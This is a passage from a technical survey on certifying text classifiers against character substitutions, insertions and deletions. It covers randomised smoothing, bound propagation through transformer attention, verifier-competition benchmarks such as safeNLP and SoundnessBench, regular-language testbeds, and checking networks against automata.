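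Depth is a problem for this method too. Nominal and verified accuracy both fell as the researchers went from one convolutional layer to four, and they suspect that the training signal fades as it passes through the rescaled layers. Transformers are a more basic obstacle because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most transformers also take tokens as input instead of characters, and changing one letter can alter how the text splits into tokens.

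### Voting on partial copies of the text

*SAFER* uses randomised smoothing, which runs an existing classifier (the base classifier) on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier.

The simplest version for substitutions hides characters, an idea that Levine and Feizi proposed for the pixels of images in 2020. For a text of n characters, it picks k positions at random, shows the base classifier the characters there and masks the rest. Let p be the probability that the base classifier then gives the label y. If an adversary replaces δ characters, the k visible positions include none of them with probability C(n − δ, k)/C(n, k), because all k must come from the n − δ unchanged positions. In that case the base classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before. The substitutions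 can therefore make a difference only with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − δ, k)/C(n, k)

and they lower p by at most Δ. If p − Δ is still above ½, the smoothed classifier must still answer y.

With n = 100, k = 10 and δ = 3, the fraction is (90·89·88)/(100·99·98) ≈ 0.73, so Δ is about 0.27. The certificate requires the base classifier to output y on more than 77% of the partial copies at δ = 3, and on nearly 98% at δ = 6. At δ = 7, Δ is 0.53, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Showing fewer characters makes larger radii possible (with k = 5, Δ at δ = 3 is only 0.14), but the base classifier has to identify the topic of a text from five of its characters.

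On "at least two a's", the method can fail to certify "banana" even when its vote is correct on every six-letter string. One example is a base classifier that sees two of the six letters and answers "at least two" if either is an "a". The probability of that answer is 1/3 for a string with one "a", 0.6 with two, 0.8 with three and higher with more, so the vote is always correct. But at δ = 1, Δ is 1/3 and the certificate requires a vote share above 5/6, while "banana" has only 0.8. The certificate misses the exact radius of 1 because it uses only the vote share and must allow for the worst base classifier with that share.

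No classifier of this kind can compute parity, whatever its base classifier. For strings of a's and b's of a given length, with the visible positions fixed, switching a hidden letter between "a" and "b" changes the parity but not the base classifier's input. The base classifier therefore outputs "even" for exactly as many odd strings as even ones. The average vote for "even" is then the same over both groups, so it cannot be above ½ for every even string and below ½ for every odd one.

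### Deleting instead of masking

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete each character independently with probability p_del and close the gaps, which extends the certificate to insertions and deletions. If the adversary makes δ substitutions, the random step deletes all of the affected characters with probability p_del^δ, and what remains could equally have come from the original. A vote share μ can therefore fall by at most 1 − p_del^δ. With a threshold of ½, the certified radius is

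log(1.5 − μ) / log p_del

rounded down.

The bound is better if the adversary can only insert or only delete. With p_del = 0.9 and μ = 0.9, the classifier is certified against four substitutions, five insertions or fifteen deletions. Substitution is the worst case because one edit both removes a character and adds one. The certificate for any mixture of the three operations is therefore the same as for substitutions alone.

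Calculating μ exactly would take 2^n runs, since any subset of the characters may survive. Huang, Marchant and colleagues estimate it from a sample instead. They use one batch of random deletions to find the most common label and a second, independent batch to compute a lower confidence bound on that label's vote share. If the bound is too low, the procedure abstains. At a confidence level of 95%, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and a user who wants a smaller risk needs more samples or has to accept smaller radii. The certificate does not cover the base classifier run on the full text, and one substitution may still fool that classifier.

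The main experiment concerned malware, where an attacker can often add bytes to a program without affecting what it does. With MalConv, a network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, Huang, Marchant and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. Certification took on the order of a thousand runs per file, while trying every variant would have taken more than 10^308. With a threshold of ½, a radius of 128 is possible only if p_del is at least 0.9946, so the base classifier receives at most about one byte in 185. Executable files are long enough to remain recognisable after that, but a 240-character news summary would be left with only one or two characters.

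Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared RS-Del with LipsLev on text, using p_del = 0.9 and 5,000 runs. On AG News, deletion lowered nominal accuracy from 74.80% to 48.20%, and RS-Del certified only 4.60% of texts at distance 1. On SST it certified 22.40%, more than LipsLev's 14.57% for the same networks. The comparison puts RS-Del at a disadvantage because it was applied to networks trained for LipsLev. Huang, Marchant and colleagues train the base classifier on texts with random deletions because smoothing generally works badly with conventionally trained classifiers.

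A fixed deletion rate is poorly suited to texts that vary greatly in length, so *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the rate depend on the input. Other recent work, such as *CluCERT*, also continues to use smoothing, probably because it is the only one of these approaches that places no conditions on the network.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Edits | Networks | Guarantee | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
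| ARC | any listed kinds, each with its own budget | LSTMs and related recurrent networks | proof | grows with the length and with the product of the budgets |
| ARC-Tran | as for ARC; tested on duplicated words and synonyms | decoder-only transformers with one layer | proof | as for ARC, with attention computed in sequence |
| LipsLev | substitution of any character | convolutional, preferably with one layer | proof | one run |
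| Random masking | substitution of any character | any | high probability, smoothed classifier only | thousands of runs |
| Random deletion | substitutions, insertions and deletions | any | high probability, smoothed classifier only | thousands of runs |

LipsLev's speed suits a filter that must process a stream of messages, but the network has to be built for it and loses a good deal of accuracy. Smoothing suits a large model that its user can query but not inspect, if the texts are long and the user can run the model thousands of times for each answer. ARC needs access to the weights and a short list of permitted edits. For letter counting, it has an advantage over a global sensitivity bound or a vote because it follows the string in the same order as the automaton and can distinguish strings with different correct answers.

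## Robustness measured in embedding space

The certificates described so far measure an adversary's changes by the number of edits to the text. The main line of work on verifying transformers instead limits how far the adversary may move the vectors that represent the text. This is mathematically convenient because a network accepts any vector as input, but most vectors do not correspond to any text.

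Let E(s) be the vector for a symbol s, which may be a character or a word. An embedding ball of radius ε around a text x contains every sequence of vectors v_1, …, v_n with

‖v_i − E(x_i)‖_p ≤ ε

at the positions the adversary may disturb, and v_i = E(x_i) everywhere else. The subscript p sets how distance is measured. L1 distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate.

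Suppose a network represents "a" by the point (0, 0), "e" by (2, 2) and "o" by (3, 0). In L2 distance, "e" is 2.83 from "a" and "o" is 3 away. A ball of radius 2.9 around the first "a" of "banana" therefore contains "e" but not "o", so a certificate for that ball covers "benana" but not "bonana". The ball also contains (1, 1) and infinitely many other points that encode no letter, and an error at any of them makes the proof impossible. Which letters the ball contains also depends on the norm. In L1 distance, "e" is 4 away and "o" is 3, so a ball of radius 3.5 contains "o" but not "e".

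With one-hot vectors, every other letter is at L2 distance √2, or about 1.41. A certificate at radius 1.4 covers no misspelling at all.

### When an embedding result covers characters

If a region of vectors contains the representation of every string in the substitution ball around x, then a proof that the network gives the same answer throughout the region also proves the invariance property at x. The simplex of substitutions contains all of these representations by construction.

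Embedding balls can also cover every permitted substitution. When at most one character may change (δ = 1), the verifier needs one ball for each position, with a radius at least as large as the distance to the farthest permitted replacement. For δ = 2, it needs one region for each pair of positions, which means 15 regions for "banana" and 513,591 for a text of 1,014 characters. A single region could let every position change at once, but it would no longer limit the number of substitutions.

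One-hot encoding can preserve the substitution budget. Each substitution changes two entries by 1, so the L1 distance between two encoded strings is exactly twice their Hamming distance. A single L1 ball of radius 2δ around the whole encoded text therefore contains the entire substitution ball. It also contains points that don't encode any string, and these can make a proof fail. For the counting network with margin c − 1.5, a ball of radius 2 around "banana" includes the point where vectors of zeros replace two of the a's. At that point c is 1 and the margin is −0.5, so the proof fails at δ = 1, even though the simplex gave a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin for the same δ.

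### Bounding attention

Recent verifiers for transformers build on *Robustness Verification for Transformers* by Shi and colleagues (2020), which bounds each unit by two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. Linear functions preserve some of the relations between units that boxes lose. If the lower bound on the margin is W·v + b, its smallest value over a ball with centre v_0 is

W·v_0 + b − ε‖W‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

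For an L1 ball, ‖W‖_q is the largest absolute value of any entry of W, because the adversary changes the output most by using the whole radius on the most sensitive coordinate.

Attention is the hard part. The score that determines how much one position attends to another is a sum of products, and both factors of each product depend on the input. The verifier therefore has to bound xy by a plane when x lies between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y. Since x − l_x and y − l_y cannot be negative, neither can their product, and multiplying it out gives

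xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

Applying the same argument to u_x − x and u_y − y gives a second plane below xy. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the two planes are 0 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the second plane is at 0.8, a much tighter bound than 0. At x = y = 0.1, the second plane is at −0.8, so the first is tighter.

Shi and colleagues always used the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. Taking the larger plane at each point would be tighter, but the result is bent, and carrying both planes through the network for every product would take exponential time. They therefore write the larger of a and b as a + ReLU(b − a). For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(t) is at least α·t, which leaves a single plane:

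(1 − α)·a + α·b

Their method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The faster one, r-BuFFeT, sets α to 0 if b − a can go further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it can go further above. The published formula computes the range of b − a only from the separate ranges of x and y, so its two ends are always equally far from zero (−1 and 1 in the example), and the rule doesn't determine which value to use. The rule is useful only with a tighter estimate of the range. The slower version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin and stops once the bound is positive.

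Liu and colleagues tested r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers for SST and Yelp reviews, with one, two, three or six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained transformer with four layers. They let one word vector move, measured the change in L1 distance and searched for the largest radius they could certify. With one layer, the results were close to those of the older method. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the older method's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times as large. On the six-layer SST model, the average task took 11 seconds with the older method, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT.

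*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the same family of planes by a different argument. Averaged over the whole rectangle of possible x and y, every mixture of the two planes is equally close to xy, so a verifier can use whichever mixture works best for the property being proved. The paper also tries planes tangent to a curved lower bound. In the example with x and y between 0 and 1, that bound is s(s − 1)/2, where s = x + y. The curved bound is closer to xy on average than any plane, but its tangent planes never improve on the mixtures. For instance, the tangent plane at s = 1.5 is s − 1.125, which is below s − 1 everywhere.

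The experiments agree. The table gives the average certified L2 radius when one word vector may move.

| Dataset and layers | Shi and colleagues | Tangent planes | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

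Huang, Wei and colleagues report an improvement over the older method in more than 85% of cases, but the improvements are modest. Mixtures increased the average radius by between 0.3% and 10% across both datasets, all depths and three norms. The factor of 3.6 for o-BuFFeT is a maximum from deeper networks. In a separate test on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, o-BuFFeT raised the lower bound on the margin by only 0.46% on average, while a better bound for softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, raised it by 1.18%.

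For text, a larger radius helps only if the ball then includes another word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their balls may contain few meaningful words. They also list variation in tokenisation as a threat that certificates could address. But if a misspelling changes the number of tokens, the altered text has a different number of vectors and so lies outside every ball around the original.

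Allowing changes to only one word vector is also restrictive. Huang, Wei and colleagues tried two at a time but left out experiments with more than three, because the certified radii would shrink too much to compare methods. They argue that their method can handle changes at every position, since attention spreads the effect of one changed word to all positions from the second layer on. But those changes all come from a single word, so they are much more restricted than independent changes to many words.

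### Regions built from sentences

Some classifiers represent a whole sentence by one vector. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) study the embedding gap, their term for the mismatch between regions of such vectors and the sentences those regions are supposed to represent. Nearly all the vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and the region may also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning.

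The researchers' main example is a chatbot that must disclose that it is not human whenever a user asks. The classifier has to recognise the question in any wording, including "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When the researchers had a language model rephrase this, it produced a sentence asking whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the embedding puts that sentence in the same region as the original, a proof that the classifier gives one answer throughout the region also proves that it misclassifies the new sentence. This is another case of the invariance fault, caused by the embedding and the rephrasing tool.

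Casadio and colleagues measure verifiability as the share of regions that a verifier can prove robust. Generalisability is how well the verified regions capture valid sentences, which they test with automatically altered sentences. In their experiments with embedding balls, improving one measure worsened the other, because small balls contained few sentences and larger ones were harder to verify.

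Their remedy is to alter a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions and draw a region around them. The convex hull would be the tightest choice, but computing it in many dimensions takes too much computation, so they use boxes, sometimes rotated to fit the points better. In the earlier example with three letters, the smallest L2 ball around "a" that contains "e" and "o" has an area of about 28, the smallest upright box has an area of 6, and the triangle between the three points has an area of 3. However, the box leaves out some points that the ball covers, such as a letter "u" at (1, −1).

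Even so, the regions built from sentences did better than balls on both measures. Casadio and colleagues compared the regions' volumes and attribute the improvement partly to size and partly to shape. Training the classifier against the worst points in these regions also made it more verifiable than ordinary data augmentation or training on balls, without making the regions less general. Their tool ANTONIO generates verification problems in this way and lets the user choose the alterations, the embedding and the training method separately.

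The benefit of the proof is less clear to me. For the sentences used to build a region, running the classifier on each one gives the same assurance with little computation. The proof adds assurance only for other sentences, and nothing guarantees that their vectors fall inside the region. To cover every substitution of one letter in "the film is not worth seeing", the region would have to contain the vectors of all 576 strings. After embedding them all, one could run the small classifier on each.

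### The safeNLP benchmark

*safeNLP* is a set of verification problems that the ANTONIO team contributed to the annual verifier competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks of the same design, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries, but its statistics list only one. Each network takes 30 numbers derived from a sentence embedding, passes them through 128 ReLU units and computes two class scores. Each has 4,226 weights and constants, far fewer than a typical language model.

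The designers altered sentences by changing characters, changing words and rephrasing whole sentences. They embedded the results with Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into a single vector, and enclosed each group of vectors in a box. A tool has 20 seconds to prove that the network gives the positive label throughout a box or to find a point where it does not. Thirteen tools entered the competition, and the table shows results for seven of them on the 1,080 *safeNLP* problems.

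| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Counted as incorrect | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 96.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | 89.2% |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 77.9% |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 76.2% |
| Agate | 162 | 0 | 661 | 15.0% |

α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. SuperSimple uses a gradient attack and linear bounds without splitting. Its attack refuted all 662 false claims, so on this benchmark the difficulty lies entirely in the proofs. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers but lost 12,900 for incorrect ones and finished below zero. Agate's developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

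The property requires the positive label at every point in a box, so a vector that represents no sentence is a valid counterexample. The networks' failure on 61% of the boxes therefore does not mean that they misclassify 662 sentences. The 418 proofs cover only the small network, not Sentence-BERT, so a new typo could move a sentence's vector out of the box.

The competition also has a benchmark of two small transformers, with two and three layers, but they classify images. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of its 200 claims. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200 and received full marks, since no tool had a counterexample. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. (Other benchmarks in the competition exist to expose them.)

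Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks and describe 23, none of which takes characters as input. Judging by their names, most of the other seven seem to involve images or vehicle control. The exceptions are a malware classifier with about 4,000 inputs and a multimodal task called "smart turn". The list does not specify the input format for either.

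## Regular-expression datasets as testbeds

In a dataset labelled by a regular expression, every input is a real string, and the expression gives the correct label for the original and for every altered version of it. By contrast, most vectors in a *safeNLP* box correspond to no sentence, and no rule gives the correct label for the sentences inside it.

There are five arguments for using regular-expression datasets as testbeds. The first, that every string has a correct label, holds without exception. The other four have exceptions: a program can generate as many examples as training needs; the designer can set the length of the strings and the size of the alphabet; the designer can make the task harder in one respect without changing the rest; and the network's answers can be checked exhaustively in small cases.

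### From seven languages to 1,800

Kleene introduced regular expressions in 1956, mainly to describe what networks of idealised nerve cells could compute. In 1982 Tomita published seven languages over a two-letter alphabet, and these became the standard test of whether a network can learn a regular language from examples. Wang and colleagues used the same seven when they calculated the distance from a string to the nearest string with a different label. None of the seven languages needs an automaton with more than four states, so they cover a narrow range of regular languages.

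*MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) provides training and test data for 1,800 regular languages, with alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 letters and automata of 2 to 613 states. The languages fall into 16 classes according to the kind of rule that defines them. "At least two a's" belongs to a class whose rules require certain letters in a certain order, though not necessarily side by side. Parity belongs to a class whose rules depend on the remainder when a count is divided by a fixed number.

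Butoi and colleagues' FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition) benchmark has only 18 languages, but 11 of them are not regular. One of these, Majority, contains the strings with more 1s than 0s.

A language's automaton gives the correct label for every string, but it does not determine how a trained network will label them. Two networks can agree on every test string and still differ on others, so only an exhaustive search or a complete verifier is guaranteed to establish a network's answers on a whole set of strings.

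Most languages provide plenty of distinct strings, but some do not. FLaRe's language Repeat 01 contains only the empty string and the strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. Its training set has about 5,000 accepted examples of up to 40 characters, but only 21 different strings qualify, so each appears hundreds of times. Van der Poel and colleagues had a similar problem with short strings. In one of their languages the shortest rejected string has 12 letters, so they set the minimum length at 20 to ensure enough accepted and rejected examples.

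### Sampling strings and making hard negatives

Of the 308,915,776 possible six-letter strings, 6,181,401 (2%) have at least two a's. A program that always answered "fewer than two" would therefore be right on 98% of strings drawn at random. For this reason, both benchmarks use accepted and rejected strings in equal or nearly equal numbers.

To draw accepted strings efficiently, a program can count the ways to finish a string from each state of the automaton. Let N_i(q) be the number of strings of i letters that lead from state q to an accepting state. N_0(q) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 if it is not. For longer strings,

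N_{i+1}(q) = Σ_σ N_i(next(q, σ))

where next(q, σ) is the state that the letter σ leads to from q. With i + 1 letters still to write, the program chooses σ with probability N_i(next(q, σ)) / N_{i+1}(q), which makes every accepted string of the chosen length equally likely. In the six-letter example, the first letter is an "a" with probability 2,115,751 / 6,181,401, or 34%, compared with 1 in 26 for a random string.

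MLRegTest weights its automata to get the same uniform distribution. Van der Poel and colleagues explain the problem with giving every permitted letter the same chance at each step, using the example of a language over 64 letters whose strings must contain "aa". Two random letters form "aa" with a probability of 1 in 4,096, so a 20-letter string usually nears its end without "aa" and must then end with it. A network could score well on such data by looking at the last two letters.

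Butoi and colleagues choose a length first, then sample a string of that length from a distribution that gives each transition out of a state the same weight. This avoids the pile-up at the end, but accepted strings of the same length can have different probabilities. Two datasets for one expression may therefore differ in which strings are common, and this difference affects a network's score.

Rejected strings drawn at random are often too easy to classify. In the six-letter example, 81% of them contain no "a". A network that only checked whether a string contains an "a" would be right on that 81% and on every accepted string, so it would score 90% on a balanced test.

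For this reason MLRegTest also has test sets made of pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected string at edit distance 1. For "at least two a's", the accepted string in each pair must have exactly two a's and the rejected string exactly one. The network that checks for one "a" then gets every rejected string wrong and scores 50%. Van der Poel and colleagues call these test sets adversarial, but every network gets the same pairs, not pairs chosen to attack it, so the scores are not adversarial accuracies of the kind researchers report for a substitution budget.

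FLaRe makes hard negatives in a more general way. Half the time it generates a random string, and otherwise it takes an accepted string and applies random insertions, deletions and replacements, usually very few. Some edited strings are still in the language, so the program checks each one and tries again if necessary. Butoi and colleagues note that this becomes impractical for languages that exclude very few strings.

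Both benchmarks mix the three kinds of edit. A dataset for testing robustness to substitution would use replacements only. Both strings in a pair at distance 1 would then have an exact radius of 0.

### High scores on random strings

Van der Poel and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer and a GRU (gated recurrent unit) on each language. A GRU uses gates to control its memory, like an LSTM, but has only one state vector. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, each 20 to 29 letters long, and trained 21,600 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy over all networks and languages.

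| Test strings | Random | Pairs at edit distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 letters | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31 to 50 letters | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by about five points on longer strings and by about 15 on the pairs. A high score on random strings is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the rule. The second column matters more for robustness, because an adversary with a substitution budget looks for strings like these, which are a small change away from the other label. The first column might matter more to someone who expects only random strings.

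The GRU averaged 90.6% over all the tests, compared with 82.6% for the transformer, 82.5% for the LSTM and 79.0% for the simple recurrent network. The GRU had roughly 13,000 to 15,000 weights, while the LSTM had more than half a million and the transformer had more than a million.

### Changing one factor at a time

The number of states in the automaton predicts accuracy poorly, though it seems a natural measure of difficulty. Across MLRegTest, the rank correlation between the two was −0.10, or −0.17 for networks with the largest training set. The strongest correlation van der Poel and colleagues found was −0.50, for GRUs with the largest training set on the short pairs.

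Generating automata at random does not give a good range of difficulty. When van der Poel and colleagues generated automata with even odds for every transition and every accepting state, about 88% belonged to one of the simplest classes, in which a string is accepted unless it contains certain forbidden substrings. A network could therefore do well on a large collection of random automata without retaining information for long.

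Languages that depend only on a remainder had the lowest average accuracy of any class, 77.0%, compared with 81.3% for the class that includes "at least two a's". The order of the other classes is hard to explain. The class with the highest average, 88.4%, is among the more complex ones in theory, and van der Poel and colleagues suspect that the languages they chose to represent it were unusually easy.

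It is difficult to change only one property of a dataset, as alphabet size shows. Average accuracy rose from 81.2% with 4 letters to 84.2% with 16 and 85.6% with 64. But a larger alphabet also makes each letter rarer, which can make a counting task easier. Suppose a classifier for parity counts a's correctly up to three and answers "even" for any higher number. On random strings of 25 letters, with equal numbers of odd and even ones, it scores 57% if the alphabet has 4 letters and 98.5% if it has 16. The parity rule is the same in both cases, but few strings over the larger alphabet have more than three a's. To vary the alphabet alone, a designer would have to keep the distribution of the counts fixed.

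### Parity and sensitivity to single characters

Results varied especially widely on MLRegTest's language of strings with an even number of a's, which uses a 16-letter alphabet. After training on 1,000 strings, the GRU scored 99.96% on the long pairs and the transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and the simple recurrent network were at chance.

FLaRe's version of parity asks for an odd number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and it gives a very different ranking. The training strings had up to 40 characters and the test strings up to 500. The best LSTM and the best simple recurrent network both reached 100%, and the best transformer only 60%. (Butoi and colleagues did not test GRUs.)

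Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. FLaRe's training set has 10,000 strings, including very short ones, while MLRegTest has none shorter than 20 letters, and van der Poel and colleagues suggest that short strings may be especially important for learning. MLRegTest's results also come from only one network per setting, and accuracy can vary greatly by chance between training runs. Ten LSTMs trained on FLaRe's parity data averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The larger alphabet may partly explain the transformer's 80.92%. The classifier that counts only to three would score 92.5% on random strings of 40 letters without having learned parity.

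One explanation for the transformers' trouble is sensitivity, the number of positions in a string where changing the character changes the right answer. For parity, that is every position. Attention takes a weighted average over the string, and if the relevance scores all lie within a range of R, no position in a string of n characters can have a weight above e^R / n. With equal weights, changing one character in a string of 500 moves the average by 0.002. To compute parity from that average, the rest of the network would have to switch its answer at each of 500 such steps. A recurrent network only needs to remember one of two states and switch between them at every 1.

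The table compares the average sensitivity of five FLaRe languages, over all strings of 500 characters, with the mean accuracy of ten networks on test strings of up to 500 characters. The language First contains the strings that begin with 1, and Even Pairs contains those whose first and last characters are the same.

| Language | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 98% | 94% |
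| Even Pairs | 2 | 99% | 83% |
| Majority | about 18 | 97% | 95% |
| Parity | 500 | 56% | 90% |
| Repeat 01 | almost 0 | 72% | 97% |

Repeat 01 looks like an exception only because its sensitivity is averaged over all strings. Only one string of 500 characters is in the language, so changing a character in a random string almost never changes the answer. But changing any character in that one string makes the answer "no". About half of FLaRe's test examples are accepted strings, and many of the rest are only a few edits away from one, so the test concentrates on where sensitivity is high.

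The bound on attention weights does not prove that a transformer cannot learn parity, because relevance scores can grow with training and later layers can magnify small differences. Van der Poel and colleagues cite proofs that certain kinds of transformer cannot express counting by remainders, but those proofs depend on the details of the design. Butoi and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin (2024) for a different obstacle, which is that training may be biased against reaching a solution even where the architecture can represent it. The results from Butoi and colleagues fit either account. All of these networks were small and trained from scratch, so the accuracies do not carry over to large pretrained models.

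High sensitivity also makes parity a bad match for the invariance property. Low-sensitivity languages such as Majority suit both transformers and the invariance property better, so a benchmark of only such languages would make both look better than they are.

### Checking small instances exhaustively

For a 40-letter string over a 16-letter alphabet, the substitution ball contains 601 strings at δ = 1, 176,101 at δ = 2 and about 33.5 million at δ = 3. With a two-letter alphabet, it contains only 10,701 at δ = 3. If the binary strings are short, it is possible to check the whole language at a given length, since there are only 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20.

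Such a check can reveal much that test accuracy does not. An accuracy of 99.96% means four errors per 10,000 strings. If these errors occurred independently, about 21% of the balls of 601 strings would contain at least one. In practice errors probably cluster, which would leave more balls error-free, but test accuracy alone cannot show how many.

Instances small enough to enumerate are useful for testing a verifier, even though they don't need one, because enumeration gives the exhaustive accuracy against which to measure it. The comparison may not hold for longer strings or deeper networks, where bounds are usually looser.

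The memory task of Jia and colleagues, in which an LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy, amounts to recognizing a regular language, the set of sequences whose first and last words are the same. With m words in the vocabulary, the automaton needs 2m + 1 states. One is the start state, and each possible first word has two more, depending on whether the latest word matches it. With a two-word vocabulary, the task is FLaRe's Even Pairs.

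The LSTM's state had 300 numbers. Jia and colleagues trained it for 117 passes on 4,000 random sequences of three to ten words, leaving out the certified objective for the first 50 passes.

On film reviews, the same paper reports a certified accuracy of 63.0% for an LSTM and an accuracy of 64.7% under attack. The bounds can therefore account for at most 1.7 points of the certified accuracy's shortfall from 100%. The other 35.3 points come from reviews that the network got wrong, either as written or after the attack. The reviews were much longer than ten words and had no exact rule for the right answer, so the comparison with the memory task doesn't isolate a single cause.

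The perfect score also depends on protecting the first and last words from the adversary, and a certificate for ten words gives no assurance about much longer sequences. FLaRe's LSTMs, with ordinary training on strings of up to 40 characters, averaged 83% on Even Pairs when tested on strings of up to 500.

### Planted counterexamples

A testbed can also expose false proofs, which may go unnoticed when nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verifier competition, for example, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver.

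Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this episode in *SoundnessBench* and propose planting counterexamples in advance as a remedy. Their inputs are random vectors of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, each randomly assigned one of two labels. For half of these vectors, they choose a point near the edge of the permitted region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist attacks everywhere else. They then run much stronger attacks and keep only the counterexamples that these attacks fail to find, which left 206 across 26 networks. The property is false in all of these cases, so any claimed proof of it must be wrong.

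Three well-known verifiers made such claims. On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their settings, reported proofs for all ten of the planted counterexamples. Both tools computed their bounds with the same library, which wrongly assumed that each pooling window starts where the previous one ends. Its developers have since fixed the error. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed it, because they shared it. This weakens the case for the usual practice of trusting a result when several verifiers agree on it. The 2023 version of Marabou, for reasons still unknown, claimed false proofs for at least 90% of the planted counterexamples in the vision transformers and for all of those in one other network.

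Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept the networks and data small. They liken their method to fuzzing, in which programmers try to make software fail by feeding it simple artificial inputs. Most verifiers would run out of time on a large network, and a result of "unknown" reveals no bug. Even at this scale, α,β-CROWN proved at most 45% of the ordinary problems on the networks with one convolutional layer.

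Developers can't know the right answer in advance because the benchmark includes ordinary problems with no planted counterexample. A version for the 2025 competition left out the ordinary problems. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a developer could avoid penalties by making the tool never report a proof there. The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench problems in its main track.

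SoundnessBench uses vectors rather than text, and Zhou and colleagues know the right verdict only where they planted a counterexample. For a classifier of "at least two a's", running the network on all 9,526 strings around "banana" at δ = 2 gives the right verdict whether or not a counterexample exists. This would expose both a false proof and a failure to prove something true. However, a verifier that claims a bound for the whole simplex may be wrong at a point that encodes no string, and checking the strings would not reveal this.

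Strings also avoid some of the rounding problems that complicate such tests. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted region, because any tolerance there changes the problem and can make a true property false. One-hot encoded inputs don't need such a tolerance, since they consist of exact zeros and ones. Rounding can still affect the scores that the network computes, so the competition allows a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs. The organisers don't penalise a tool whose counterexample fails by less than this, but they don't use that counterexample to refute another tool's proof.

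## Checking a trained network against an automaton

Running a network on all 9,526 strings within δ = 2 substitutions of "banana" checks that ball completely but leaves every other string untested. The automaton for "at least two a's" gives the right answer for strings of any length. If a network agreed with the automaton on every string, the agreement property would hold around every string and for every budget, without a separate check of each ball.

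Two automata can be compared exactly, although no test can cover infinitely many strings. The method runs both on the same string and records the pair of states they are in. Suppose the first automaton is the correct one and the second, with states 0 to 3, accepts strings with at least three a's. Successive a's move the pair from (0, 0) to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3), and no other pair can occur. At (2, 2) the first automaton accepts and the second rejects, so "aa" is a counterexample. Two automata with m and n states have at most m·n pairs, so the search through them always ends, and its result holds for strings of every length.

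The search can also check for errors in one direction only. Here it finds no pair in which the second automaton accepts and the first rejects, so the second automaton never wrongly accepts a string, although it rejects every string with exactly two a's.

### Learning an automaton from queries

To apply this method to a network, we first need an automaton that behaves like it. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, learns such an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the label of a single string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct on every string, and if it is not, the answer must include a counterexample.

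L\* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and fills each cell with the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. For the language "at least two a's" over the letters a and b, the only suffix at first is the empty one. The empty string, "a" and "b" all have the label "no", so L\* proposes an automaton with a single state that rejects everything. The string "aa" is a counterexample. Adding an "a" to the prefix "a" gives an accepted string, while adding it to the empty prefix does not, so L\* makes "a" a new column.

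| Prefix | Label | Label after adding "a" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | 0 |
| a | no | yes | 1 |
| aa | yes | yes | 2 |
| b | no | no | 0 |
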